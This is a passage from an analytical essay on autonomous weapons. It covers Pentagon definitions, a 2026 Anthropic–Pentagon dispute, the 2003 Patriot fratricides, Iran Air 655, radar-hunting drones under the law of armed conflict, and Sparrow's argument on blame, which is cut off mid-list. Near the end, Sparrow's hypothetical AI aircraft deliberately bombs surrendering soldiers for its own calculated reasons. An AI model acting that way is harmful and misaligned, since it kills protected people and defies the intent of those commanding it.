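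If the pilot had seen no bombers and fired the missile into an area where some were likely to be, the missile would be selecting the target. So a weapon's category can depend on how crews use it. The directive does not specify how likely it must be that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's field, and a large field or a long flight makes it harder to keep other aircraft out.

### The argument over definitions in 2026

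The missile shows why some experts want to revise the definitions. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article for the law and policy site Just Security, Tan (2026) argues that people use the terms interchangeably and that the Pentagon should tighten its existing definitions. Tan also observes that some weapons have the technology to choose targets and are semi-autonomous only because the rules for using them forbid it.

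This distinction matters in practice because engineers would need months to add target recognition to a missile that lacks it, and would have to test the result, while a commander can change a procedure in an afternoon. The directive partly guards against this by forbidding commanders to use or modify exempt weapons in ways that would require senior approval, unless they obtain it. That protection depends on commanders' compliance. Gubrud had made a related complaint about the 2012 version, arguing that it allowed weapons, including ones meant to kill people, once officials could label them semi-autonomous.

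Sari points out that most definitions of an autonomous weapon rely on target selection, but there is no generally accepted account of what selecting a target involves. The directive's glossary defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. If software proposes 40 launchers and an operator accepts them all within a minute, the operator has formally selected 40 targets. A definition based only on who made the final choice would not distinguish this operator from one who studied each image.

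The Congressional Research Service had already found in 2016 that human targeting was a poor test of autonomy. The test is too broad because it would cover ordinary cruise missiles, whose crews often do not know which people are inside the enemy base they fire at. It is also too narrow because it would exclude a robot with a gun that killed everyone at a location chosen by a person, which most people would still consider autonomous. The service proposed judging autonomy by how precisely people specify what to attack, where and when, and by how much freedom the weapon has in carrying out the attack. By this measure, the fighter limited to one box for two hours is less autonomous than one given a week and a whole coastline, though the directive puts both in the same category.

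In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Bondar and Mande argue for a wider definition of autonomous weapons. It would cover any software agent that can select and engage targets, whether it runs in a munition or in a headquarters. They say officials still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, although the decision to strike increasingly comes from software that combines sensor data, chooses targets and assigns weapons to them. They expect such software to work soon without an operator in the loop.

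The present definition may already cover much of this. If headquarters software picks a target and a drone attacks it, no operator has selected the target, so the drone and software together do not meet the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. The more likely problem is that nobody submits the combination for review, because the office that buys the drone may regard it as a weapon that obeys orders and the office that buys the software may regard it as a planning tool. A rule naming the office responsible would help. Bondar and Mande go further and would include any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could cover software that only plans fuel deliveries or sorts photographs. Reviewing all of it would leave officials less time for the software that chooses targets.

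### Does "appropriate" set a minimum?

Human Rights Watch considers the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. One weakness is that the directive requires "appropriate" human judgment without setting a minimum. One commander might approve each target, another might approve attacks anywhere in a small area of sea for an hour, and a third might approve attacks anywhere on a long coastline for a week. The directive requires the aircraft to stay within the area and time its commander intends, but does not limit either. The law of armed conflict would probably prohibit the third order if there were civilians along the coast, but it would do so even without the directive, so the requirement of appropriate judgment may add little.

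Defenders reply that the right level of judgment depends on the mission. Horowitz thinks autonomous weapons are easiest to use responsibly against ships or aircraft in uncluttered surroundings. He expects an autonomous tank to need much more human oversight. A rule strict enough for the tank would stop a ship's crew from using the Phalanx in automatic mode when more missiles arrive than people can track. The US government has opposed the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners prefer, for a similar reason. It thinks the phrase implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons have.

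A critic of removing people from lethal decisions gives this reply some support. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching, and Ramos authorised an attack on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped, but he would not let it make the decision in close ground combat, where fighters hide among civilians. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean.

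Pilots and air defence crews have repeatedly mistaken friendly aircraft for hostile ones, including over Kuwait in March 2026, so Ramos is too confident when he calls the sky structured and predictable. Targets are easier to identify in empty airspace than on a city street, but that airspace may fill with airliners, allied jets and decoys during a war.

The directive's defenders are right that one level of supervision would not suit every weapon, but the Pentagon could still set a minimum for each kind of mission. For instance, it could cap the area and duration of an attack on aircraft and require a person's approval for any attack on an individual. The Pentagon is willing to write a firm rule when the stakes are high enough. Its 2022 nuclear policy promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Some fixed limits for aircraft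 would probably prove too strict in a war nobody had foreseen, but the deputy secretary could deal with that through the waiver.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tried to keep a stricter limit on autonomous weapons than the Pentagon's own. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy on 9 January that would require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with measures against the company that the magazine called coercive and unprecedented.

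The two sides disagreed about uses that the Pentagon could otherwise have approved under the directive. With an "any lawful use" clause, the only remaining limits would be the law and the Pentagon's policy at the time, and the Pentagon could loosen that policy without asking the supplier. The directive also has no category of "fully autonomous" weapons, so the two sides would have needed to agree on whether the safeguard covered a weapon with a human on the loop.

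Both positions have merit. A commander cannot base plans on a weapon that its supplier might disable during a war. But the maker of a model may know more than the buyer about how it fails, and because the Pentagon's reviews are secret, the maker cannot check whether reviewers considered those failures.

The June memorandum supported the Pentagon on the general question of control. It ordered national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company could prevent the use of, disable, or materially modify an AI system on which US forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but can grant exceptions for up to a year. The White House did not mention Anthropic in the memorandum. A remote off-switch would plainly break the new rule, and a model trained to refuse targeting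 requests might also break it. It is less clear that a written restriction would, because a contract gives a supplier grounds to object to a use but no technical means of stopping it.

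## The Patriot missile shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003

The Patriot is an American air and missile defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires interceptor missiles from the ground. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and, eleven days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard the two aircraft. The Patriot's software had to find a few hostile objects in a sky full of friendly ones, as an unmanned fighter's software would.

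The Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the attack. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so in that mode it is an autonomous weapon system with a human on the loop. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the United States built in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, considered Safeguard's logic a poor fit for the lower atmosphere, where tracks are more cluttered and ambiguous. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. The Army then came to rely on it.

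The Patriot system did well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that in 2003 Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The panel counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend at 2.48 a.m. on 23 March, which was still 22 March in Britain. According to the British inquiry's report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), the Patriot crew's display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as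 their rules of engagement allowed. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

The inquiry board found many contributory factors. One was the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they covered models from all over the world. A descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have. Narrower criteria would have spared more friendly aircraft but might have missed a weapon that intelligence officers did not know about.

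The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the crew had no reason to use the procedures for flying without a working transponder. The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted exchange that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as another contributory factor, although a transponder without power could not have answered in either mode.

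The battery was also isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew worked apart from the wider air defence network. The board thought that with a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would probably have recognised the track as a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed. An unmanned aircraft that loses its link would be in much the same position, because it would have to rely on its own sensors and any codes loaded before take-off, and could not consult anyone.

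US Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably sufficient to cause the accident. The British findings support neither explanation on its own. A working transponder would have prevented the attack, but a delay in firing probably would have too, because the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

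### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. Hawley recounts that they left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, a step that commanders had added as a safeguard. He intended only to prepare for an attack, but he either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, so his order caused the first available launcher to fire. Hawley believes that the interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up a nearby F/A-18 instead.

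The aircraft's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk after a mission near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that he had named American Patriots as one of his main worries in his last e-mail home.

Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The two accounts may describe the same order, since Hawley says bringing the launchers to ready was tantamount to ordering an attack. They differ on whether the original track came from an aircraft. The official summary did not explain how operators confused a jet with a much faster missile.

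The accounts also differ on blame. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on the same summary, says investigators found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

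### The base rate of hostile tracks

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of fighting that the Defense Science Board studied, and Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. That is about 4,600 friendly flights for each missile, which the panel rounded down to 4,000 to 1. The ratio is only a rough guide to what the crews faced, because many flights probably never came near a Patriot and several batteries may have tracked the same flight at once. The panel estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units deployed had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft.

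Software that hunts missile launchers makes more mistakes in a district full of civilian trucks, and friendly aircraft outnumbered Iraqi missiles by far more than that. Suppose that software catches 99 per cent of hostile objects and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of friendly ones. These error rates are illustrative, not measurements of the Patriot. The share of its "hostile" labels that are correct is

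(H × d) / (H × d + F × a)

where H is the number of hostile tracks, d the share of them that the software detects, F the number of friendly tracks and a the share of those that it wrongly flags. With one hostile track among 4,000 friendly ones, the software produces 0.99 correct alarms and 4 false ones on average:

0.99 / (0.99 + 4) ≈ 0.20

Only about 20 per cent of the software's hostile identifications are correct. Detecting every hostile object would barely raise that share. For 90 per cent to be correct, the software could misidentify no more than about one friendly track in 36,000 as hostile.

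The same software would look excellent on a test range. If testers showed it 1,000 hostile tracks and 1,000 friendly ones, it would raise 990 correct alarms and one false one, so 99.9 per cent of its alarms would be correct. It would do about as well in a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby. The Defense Science Board thought the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited such an attack but were a poor match for Iraq in 2003.

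The Patriot did much better than the software in the example. Hawley counts eleven engagements, of which nine, or about 82 per cent, were against real enemy missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. Even so, nearly a fifth of the engagements were mistakes. The rate of misidentification may have been higher, because a count of shootdowns leaves out any false alarms on which crews held their fire.

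A second system's report can improve these odds a great deal, but only if its errors are independent of the first's. If two systems with the illustrative error rates made unrelated mistakes, and a crew fired only when both reported a target as hostile, more than 99 per cent of the crew's targets would be hostile. The second report would add almost nothing if the same interference or software fault caused both systems to err. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, operators treated a second battery's report as confirmation. To judge how much that report added, they would have needed to know whether the same problem could cause both batteries to make the same mistake.

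### Why the human check failed

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, in severe cases even when other evidence contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two common forms: errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows an incorrect instruction from the machine. The paper gives the Patriot as an example of an error of commission.

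The Army had encouraged this trust. The British board found that crews were taught to react quickly, engage early and believe the system, and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Hawley adds that after 1991 the Army shortened training, used less experienced crews and rewarded rote drills over problem solving. He had warned of such accidents in an unpublished paper in 1992. An Army general who later asked for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People find it very hard to stay alert for an event that almost never happens, and they are slow to take over when it does.

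Bias only partly explains the Tornado shootdown. The Patriot crew checked the track by sending an identification query, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm what the display showed. They had very little contradictory evidence to ignore. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but waiting could have killed them if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile. A person whose only information comes from the weapon's own sensors and software can do little to catch their errors.

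The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the encrypted identification system and setting up safe return corridors for aircraft. The identification system's poor performance was already known from exercises, and the Board was puzzled that there had never been enough support for a lasting fix. Hawley was less hopeful about the operators, and thought it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably. The Army changed its training to teach crews to question the system, but in 2017 he reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

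After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This put a person firmly back in control, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval, so the order effectively removed the Patriot from combat. Luckily, Iraq launched no more missiles that the Patriots needed to stop.

### Iran Air Flight 655

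People have also made fatal identification errors when the computer's data were right. On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes, which carried the Aegis air defence system, was fighting Iranian patrol boats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian Airbus airliner took off to fly across the Gulf. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The ship fired two missiles and killed all 290 people aboard the airliner.

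The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian corridor. The crew misread the Aegis data and concluded that the plane was descending towards them at a fighter's speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. The defense secretary approved the findings as amended and directed that an administrative censure be withdrawn, in a memorandum published with the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

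Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes crew's error as the reverse of the Patriot problem, a bias against the automation. If the crew had accepted the altitude and speed the system reported, they would have had good reason to hold fire. *Machine Failing* (2024) disputes such a neat division between human and machine error. It traces both the Vincennes and the Patriot accidents to the way the military buys software. Contractors settle the design early and operators try it only near the end, when changes are expensive, so confusing displays end up in combat. On this view, a sailor who misreads a badly designed screen has made a mistake that an engineer helped to cause. That is a good reason to involve operators earlier, but it doesn't make the Vincennes crew's error a failure of machine identification.

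### What a fair comparison would need

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence operators, covers the Patriot cases, Iran Air 655 and the airliner shootdowns over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020. A list of mistaken shootdowns gives no error rate without a count of correct identifications.

In recent accidents it is often unclear whether a person or a machine made the error. At least one crewed Kuwaiti fighter is suspected in the loss of three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon now uses "incorrect targeting" for any attack by friendly units on US or allied forces. That term would cover both a pilot's mistake and a software fault.

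A fair comparison of crews and software would give both the same recorded radar tracks, transponder replies and messages, and the same time to decide. The recordings would have to resemble wartime conditions, with thousands of friendly aircraft for each hostile one, and include failed transponders, missing codes and interference. Testers would count missed attackers as well as wrongly chosen targets, because a weapon that never fired would never hit a friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* recounts that in 1991 a timing error in the Patriot's software prevented it from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia.

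For an unmanned fighter without a link to an operator, the test would also have to compare software alone with the pilot aided by software whom it would replace. In the Vincennes accident of 1988 and the Patriot accidents of 2003, people were working from a computer's output, so those accidents don't show how well a person or a machine performs alone.

Even a fair test would need far more than 3,000 trials. If crews attacked one friendly aircraft in every 20,000 flights, the software would have to handle about 60,000 flights without a mistake to show that it did better. That is more than coalition aircraft flew in the month of fighting in 2003. Simulators could run that many trials, but only of situations their designers had thought to include. For 2003, those would have had to include a Tornado with a failed transponder descending towards a battery without its codes.

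## Drones that hunt air-defence radars

Air-defence batteries like the Patriot find aircraft by radar, and a radar reveals its position whenever it transmits. Anti-radiation missiles home in on the signal. Crews learned to switch their radars off when they suspected an attack, or to transmit briefly and drive away. A missile stays in the air for minutes at most, so a radar that falls silent for that long often survives. Some drones can circle for hours, waiting for the crew to switch the radar back on.

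### What the Harpy can and cannot detect

The Harpy is a delta-winged loitering munition that weighs 135 kilograms, according to FlightGlobal. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), unveiled it in the early 1990s for use against radars and mobile missile launchers (Center for the Study of the Drone, *Loitering Munitions*, 2017). In a brochure, IAI (2025) calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" that searches for, identifies and attacks radars. IAI says on its website that users can launch it without knowing where the target is. They choose a kind of radar, and the Harpy selects the individual radar. It therefore meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system, although it appeared some twenty years before the Pentagon's directive.

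An anti-radiation seeker is a radio receiver. It measures the direction of a signal and features such as its frequency and the timing of its pulses, and software compares these with a stored list of radars. The seeker detects only things that transmit, so it misses an air-defence battery's missile launchers, any radar that is switched off, and the people and buildings nearby. A decoy transmitter may attract it. If both armies own the same model of radar, the signal alone does not show which army's radar sent it. Defenders can hide a radar from the seeker by switching it off, but the battery can then barely detect the aircraft it is meant to shoot down, so the attacker may achieve its aim without a strike.

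People make the important choices before launch. Intelligence staff decide which signals go on the list, and planners choose where and for how long the drone will search. A commander considers what else might be in the area and orders the launch. IAI describes the Harpy as "fire and forget", so the user has nothing more to decide after launch. The company also advertises "unmatched mission success in combat", but this claim does not indicate how often the drone has hit the wrong target.

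IAI's later models let an operator choose the target, as long as the communications link works. The larger Harop carries a camera and a satellite link, and FlightGlobal reports that an operator can select targets throughout its six-hour flight. According to Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*, the Mini Harpy combines the radar-homing seeker with a camera that an operator can use to guide it. IAI offers it with autonomous and human-controlled modes, and also markets it for use against targets that do not transmit.

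### Brown's proposal for mobile missile launchers

A transmitting radar is the easiest part of a missile battery to find. In *Bolts from Orion*, Brown (2016), a logistics specialist studying at the US Air Force's Air Command and Staff College, considered how to destroy the whole battery. He was most concerned about Russia's S-400. By his figures, it could hit aircraft 247 miles away, while one of the main American anti-radiation missiles had a range of just over 60 miles. The S-400's crew could fire and move off within minutes, and short-range guns and missiles protected the battery against incoming weapons.

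North Vietnam is thought to have rotated about 50 air-defence missile batteries among 150 sites. In 1971 the American company Teledyne Ryan delivered a drone that could fire a guided missile at the sites, but they were so well camouflaged that its operators could not find them on the drone's television picture. Pilots in F-4 fighters could not find them either.

Brown imagined four futures and compared their technical difficulty, cost and likely political opposition. In the most ambitious, a high-altitude drone with human-level intelligence would plan the attack and direct other drones. In another, large aircraft would release 500 small drones and 5,000 tiny ones to locate the air-defence batteries and overwhelm their defences. In the third, a fighter pilot would lead several self-flying drones that searched ahead and carried jammers and missiles. In the fourth, research on drones would decline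 and pilots would face the batteries without their help.

Brown recommended starting with the third. The drones could loiter longer than a crewed aircraft and turn more sharply than a human body can stand. They could lure radars into transmitting, and no pilot would die if a missile hit a drone. Brown rejected full autonomy for these attacks as too great a technological and political risk. He conceded that software could not yet judge proportionality in complex surroundings, and proposed letting the drones attack only within search boxes where civilian harm was unlikely or more acceptable given the military aim. Where the risk to civilians was high, a commander at the appropriate level would decide whether to use the drones.

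Brown was more confident about distinction, which he thought "should not be a problem". He reasoned that radar emissions identify a radar and that image-matching software could recognise the outlines of launchers and command vehicles. The second point is weaker than the first, because a launcher emits no radar signal and crews can drape it in netting or park a dummy beside it. Brown offered no test results for image matching under those conditions, and his own example from Vietnam shows how well camouflage can work.

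Brown's preferred design also involves more autonomy than its name suggests. He calls it human-machine teaming with a "man in the loop", but he wants the drones to attack battery vehicles on their own once a commander has authorised it. A person would approve a mode of operation, not each attack. At most, the pilot would be on the loop, and only while the link to the drones worked. Brown noted that Spinelli had called for officers to explore doctrine for such weapons but had not proposed any. Search boxes are a modest part of that doctrine, and they depend on the commander knowing what is inside them.

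### A radar beside a clinic

Suppose a commander sends a drone like the Harpy, with no camera and no link to an operator, to attack a particular model of air-defence radar. The search area is 20 kilometres square and contains one village and little else. The drone may attack at any time during a two-hour period. Photographs taken that morning show a radar of this model on a hillside far from any house. Forty minutes after the drone is launched, the radar's crew drive the radar down to the village, park it beside the clinic and switch it on. The drone receives the same signal it would have received from the hillside.

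**Distinction** depends mostly on work done before launch. Intelligence staff have recorded the signal and concluded that only a military radar produces it, and the drone applies their conclusion. The radar is still a military objective after it moves, and the clinic is still protected. The radar's crew may have broken the law, since medical units must not be used to shield military targets, but their violation does not remove the patients' protection. An attack aimed at the radar can therefore satisfy distinction, provided that the drone is accurate enough to hit the radar and not the clinic.

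The conclusion would be less secure if a civilian airport used a similar radar. Schmitt and Thurnher, who taught law at the US Naval War College, argue in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that an autonomous weapon should hold its fire when a reasonable attacker with the same information would be too doubtful to attack. For a radar-hunting drone, someone has to turn that standard into a number before launch by setting how closely a signal must match the list. Schmitt and Thurnher thought that more doubt might be reasonable on an active battlefield than in a quiet area. If so, a threshold suited to one could be unlawful in the other.

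The move matters most for **proportionality**. The commander made this judgement before launch, using the morning's photographs, and expected no civilian harm. The drone cannot revise it because its software receives no information about the clinic. Legally, proportionality depends on the harm the attacker could reasonably expect, not the harm that occurred. In Schmitt and Thurnher's example, an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths but causes fifteen. The attack is lawful if five would not have been excessive.

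By that standard the commander might be in the clear if there had been good reason to think that the radar would stay on the hillside. That is hard to argue about a radar on wheels, since attackers use loitering drones precisely because such radars move. A careful commander would consider everywhere the radar could go during the two hours. Suppose that there is a 2 per cent chance of its being beside the clinic when the drone strikes, and that a strike there would kill ten civilians on average. The expected number of deaths from this possibility is

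E = p × h = 0.02 × 10 = 0.2

where p is the probability and h the harm. These figures are only illustrative. Whether the commander may rely on the average depends on what counts as the attack. If it is the launch and everything that follows, the expected harm is a fraction of one death. If it is each strike, the one beside the clinic has to be justified at ten deaths, which may well be excessive for a single radar. Schmitt and Thurnher write of a commander assessing "the ensuing attacks", which points to the second reading. So does the ICRC's view that a commander must judge every strike the weapon could make.

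The commander could take several **precautions** to avoid the problem, nearly all of them before take-off. The clinic is on the map, so planners could exclude the village from the search area. This would work only if the drone could locate both itself and the radar accurately while the enemy jammed satellite navigation. The commander could also shorten the mission or send a surveillance aircraft first. Schmitt and Thurnher think the law requires such outside help when it would measurably improve identification and is militarily feasible. Sending the aircraft might not be feasible if it would probably be shot down.

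As a precaution, attackers must choose the weapon likely to cause the least civilian harm among those that offer a similar military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that an autonomous weapon is unlawful if an available human-controlled one would do less collateral damage without reducing the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. If the commander had a Harop with a working link, its operator might see the clinic and wait for the radar to leave, so the commander would have to use it instead of the Harpy. If jamming made the link useless, the operator could no longer do this, and the Harpy might become lawful again.

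Attackers must also cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the attack would cause excessive harm. Suppose a surveillance aircraft photographs the radar beside the clinic while the drone is still circling. The commander now knows about the clinic, which the drone cannot detect, but cannot call the drone off. Schmitt and Thurnher observe that in areas with heavy jamming, the launch will probably be the last opportunity for human judgement. That is a good reason to require stronger evidence before launching a weapon that nobody can recall.

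A **weapons review** takes place long before any attack. Lawyers ask whether the weapon would be unlawful in its normal, intended use. In the US Air Force's version, as Schmitt and Thurnher set it out, they check whether a specific rule forbids the weapon, whether it is calculated to cause superfluous injury, and whether users can direct it at a specific military objective. Reviewers generally leave out proportionality because it depends on the circumstances of each attack, which they do not yet know.

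Reviewers could still assess much of the risk to the clinic, but they would need test data on civilian radars with similar signals, on the accuracy of the dive, and on what the drone does when it loses satellite navigation. They could limit approval to thinly populated areas. They would have to decide which changes need a fresh review. Adding one radar to the list gives the drone a new kind of target, even though it looks like routine maintenance. Schmitt and Thurnher think that any significant modification requires review, but this does not settle whether a new entry on the list is significant.

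### Can commanders judge in advance?

In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch (2012) urged governments to ban fully autonomous weapons pre-emptively. It argued that these weapons could not tell soldiers from civilians, especially in wars where fighters wear no uniform and may be identifiable only by their intentions. It also argued that proportionality "requires more than a balancing of quantitative data", and that no programmer could reproduce the human judgement involved. Human Rights Watch added that machines would lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from killing, and that the difficulty of holding anyone accountable would weaken the law's power to deter. Philosophers had already discussed the moral side of this last objection.

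Schmitt and Thurnher reply that this confuses an unlawful weapon with an unlawful use of a lawful one. Iraq's Scud missiles were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities in 1991, but Iraq could have fired them lawfully at troops in open desert. In the same way, they argue, an army could lawfully use an autonomous weapon that could not recognise civilians at all, as long as it used the weapon where there were none. The weapon would need limits on where it could go and, arguably, on how long it could operate.

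Schmitt and Thurnher's other main point is that people make the judgement in advance, when they program the weapon and when they decide to launch it, so the machine does not have to. People might set a maximum level of expected civilian harm for each type of target, above which the weapon would not attack. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that a limit of one civilian for an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. A commander who thought even that limit too high would not use the weapon. A commander who sent a weapon that could not recognise civilians into a crowded area would commit a war crime.

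Schmitt and Thurnher also reject the argument that autonomous weapons should be banned because they lack compassion. They write that emotions can restrain people, but that unchecked emotions have also led to atrocities.

*Beyond the Ban*, an article comparing machines with human soldiers, labels the two camps in this debate "techno-pessimists" and "techno-optimists". The labels fit this exchange only partly. Schmitt and Thurnher make optimistic forecasts about sensors and artificial intelligence, but their central argument also applies to a crude machine. The Harpy illustrates this, although they wrote in 2013 that no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage. The Harpy cannot read intentions or feel compassion, but it does not need those abilities to attack a radar on an empty hillside.

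Human Rights Watch was therefore wrong to infer from the machine's limitations that no use could be lawful. Its objection is much stronger when the commander does not know what surrounds the target. A drone that cannot count civilians cannot apply a limit of one civilian per target, so the only safe assumption is that it will strike whatever the surroundings. Better software alone would not help, because the drone's receiver cannot detect the patients. A camera might show a building, but the software would still have to establish that it was a clinic and estimate how many people were inside.

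The ICRC's current position falls between the two. In a 2011 report that Schmitt and Thurnher quote, it wrote that the crucial question was how new technologies are used in the circumstances. In its 2026 paper, the ICRC still accepts judgements made before launch, provided that target, area and time are narrowly limited. But it wants new treaty rules to impose these limits, whereas Schmitt and Thurnher considered the existing law robust enough.

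They also disagree about what software may decide. Schmitt and Thurnher expected future weapons to adjust their own thresholds in flight, for instance by accepting more civilian harm if they found a group of tanks instead of one. This is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's position that people must make the legal judgements. A commander could approve the formula for setting the threshold in advance, but would not know what threshold the weapon would apply, or where.

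### Open sea, an isolated battery and a city

Time limits matter because a commander's information goes out of date. If a radar vehicle can travel at speed v in any direction, then after time t it may be anywhere in an area of

A = π(vt)²

A vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres after 15 minutes, and about 20,000 after two hours. Roads and hills reduce these figures, but the area grows with the square of the time, so a mission eight times as long can cover 64 times as much ground. A boundary on the search area caps this growth if the drone ignores every radar outside it. The commander then needs to know only what is inside the boundary and whether that information will still be accurate when the mission ends.

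The open sea is the easiest case. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of warships using such weapons on the high seas, far from shipping routes, where there is almost nobody else to hit. An enemy warship may move faster than a radar truck, but at sea it has no civilian buildings beside it. The main danger is that the drone will hit a passing merchant ship, which also carries a radar. Some warships use the same navigation radars as merchant ships, so planners would have to limit the drone's target list to exclusively military signals. A warship's captain could then escape attack by switching off the military radar. The drone would miss a lawful target, but that is a much less serious error than sinking a merchant ship.

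An isolated battery in the desert is almost as simple. A commander can check every settlement and road within reach, and if none are close by, nearly everywhere the radar might go is an acceptable place to attack it. A herder or an ambulance could still arrive, and the drone would not notice the crew trying to surrender. These risks are small over half an hour but harder to dismiss over a day.

In a city there may be no acceptable place for the drone to strike. Almost everywhere a radar could park is close to homes, and the number of people nearby changes from hour to hour. Buildings also reflect radio signals, which can cause a receiver to get the radar's location wrong. The commander could not check all the possible sites before launch, and any check would soon be out of date. An attack might still be lawful against an important radar on a large military base, but elsewhere someone would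 normally need to look at the target shortly before the strike.

Restricting autonomous drones to unpopulated areas gives defenders an incentive to move their radars into towns. Using civilians as a shield is unlawful, but a government defending its capital also has ordinary military reasons to keep batteries there. The attacker will have to deal with those batteries by other means, including crewed aircraft flying within range of their missiles.

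## Sparrow's bombed column and the question of blame

If a radar-hunting drone hits a clinic, investigators can ask what its commander knew when launching it. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) imagined an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence that makes much more of the decision to attack than such a drone does. The aircraft finds and bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender.

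Sparrow stipulates that the attack was deliberate. The aircraft identified the soldiers correctly, its orders were clear and it knew what the bombs would do. It also had reasons for attacking. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or wanted to frighten other soldiers or avenge robots that the enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when there is no pilot.

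### The argument step by step

1. People who fight a just war must ensure that someone can answer for the deaths they cause.
2. If a weapon typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes, using it is wrong.
3. Once a weapon is autonomous enough, nobody can fairly blame its programmers, the officer who sent it or the machine itself.
4. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

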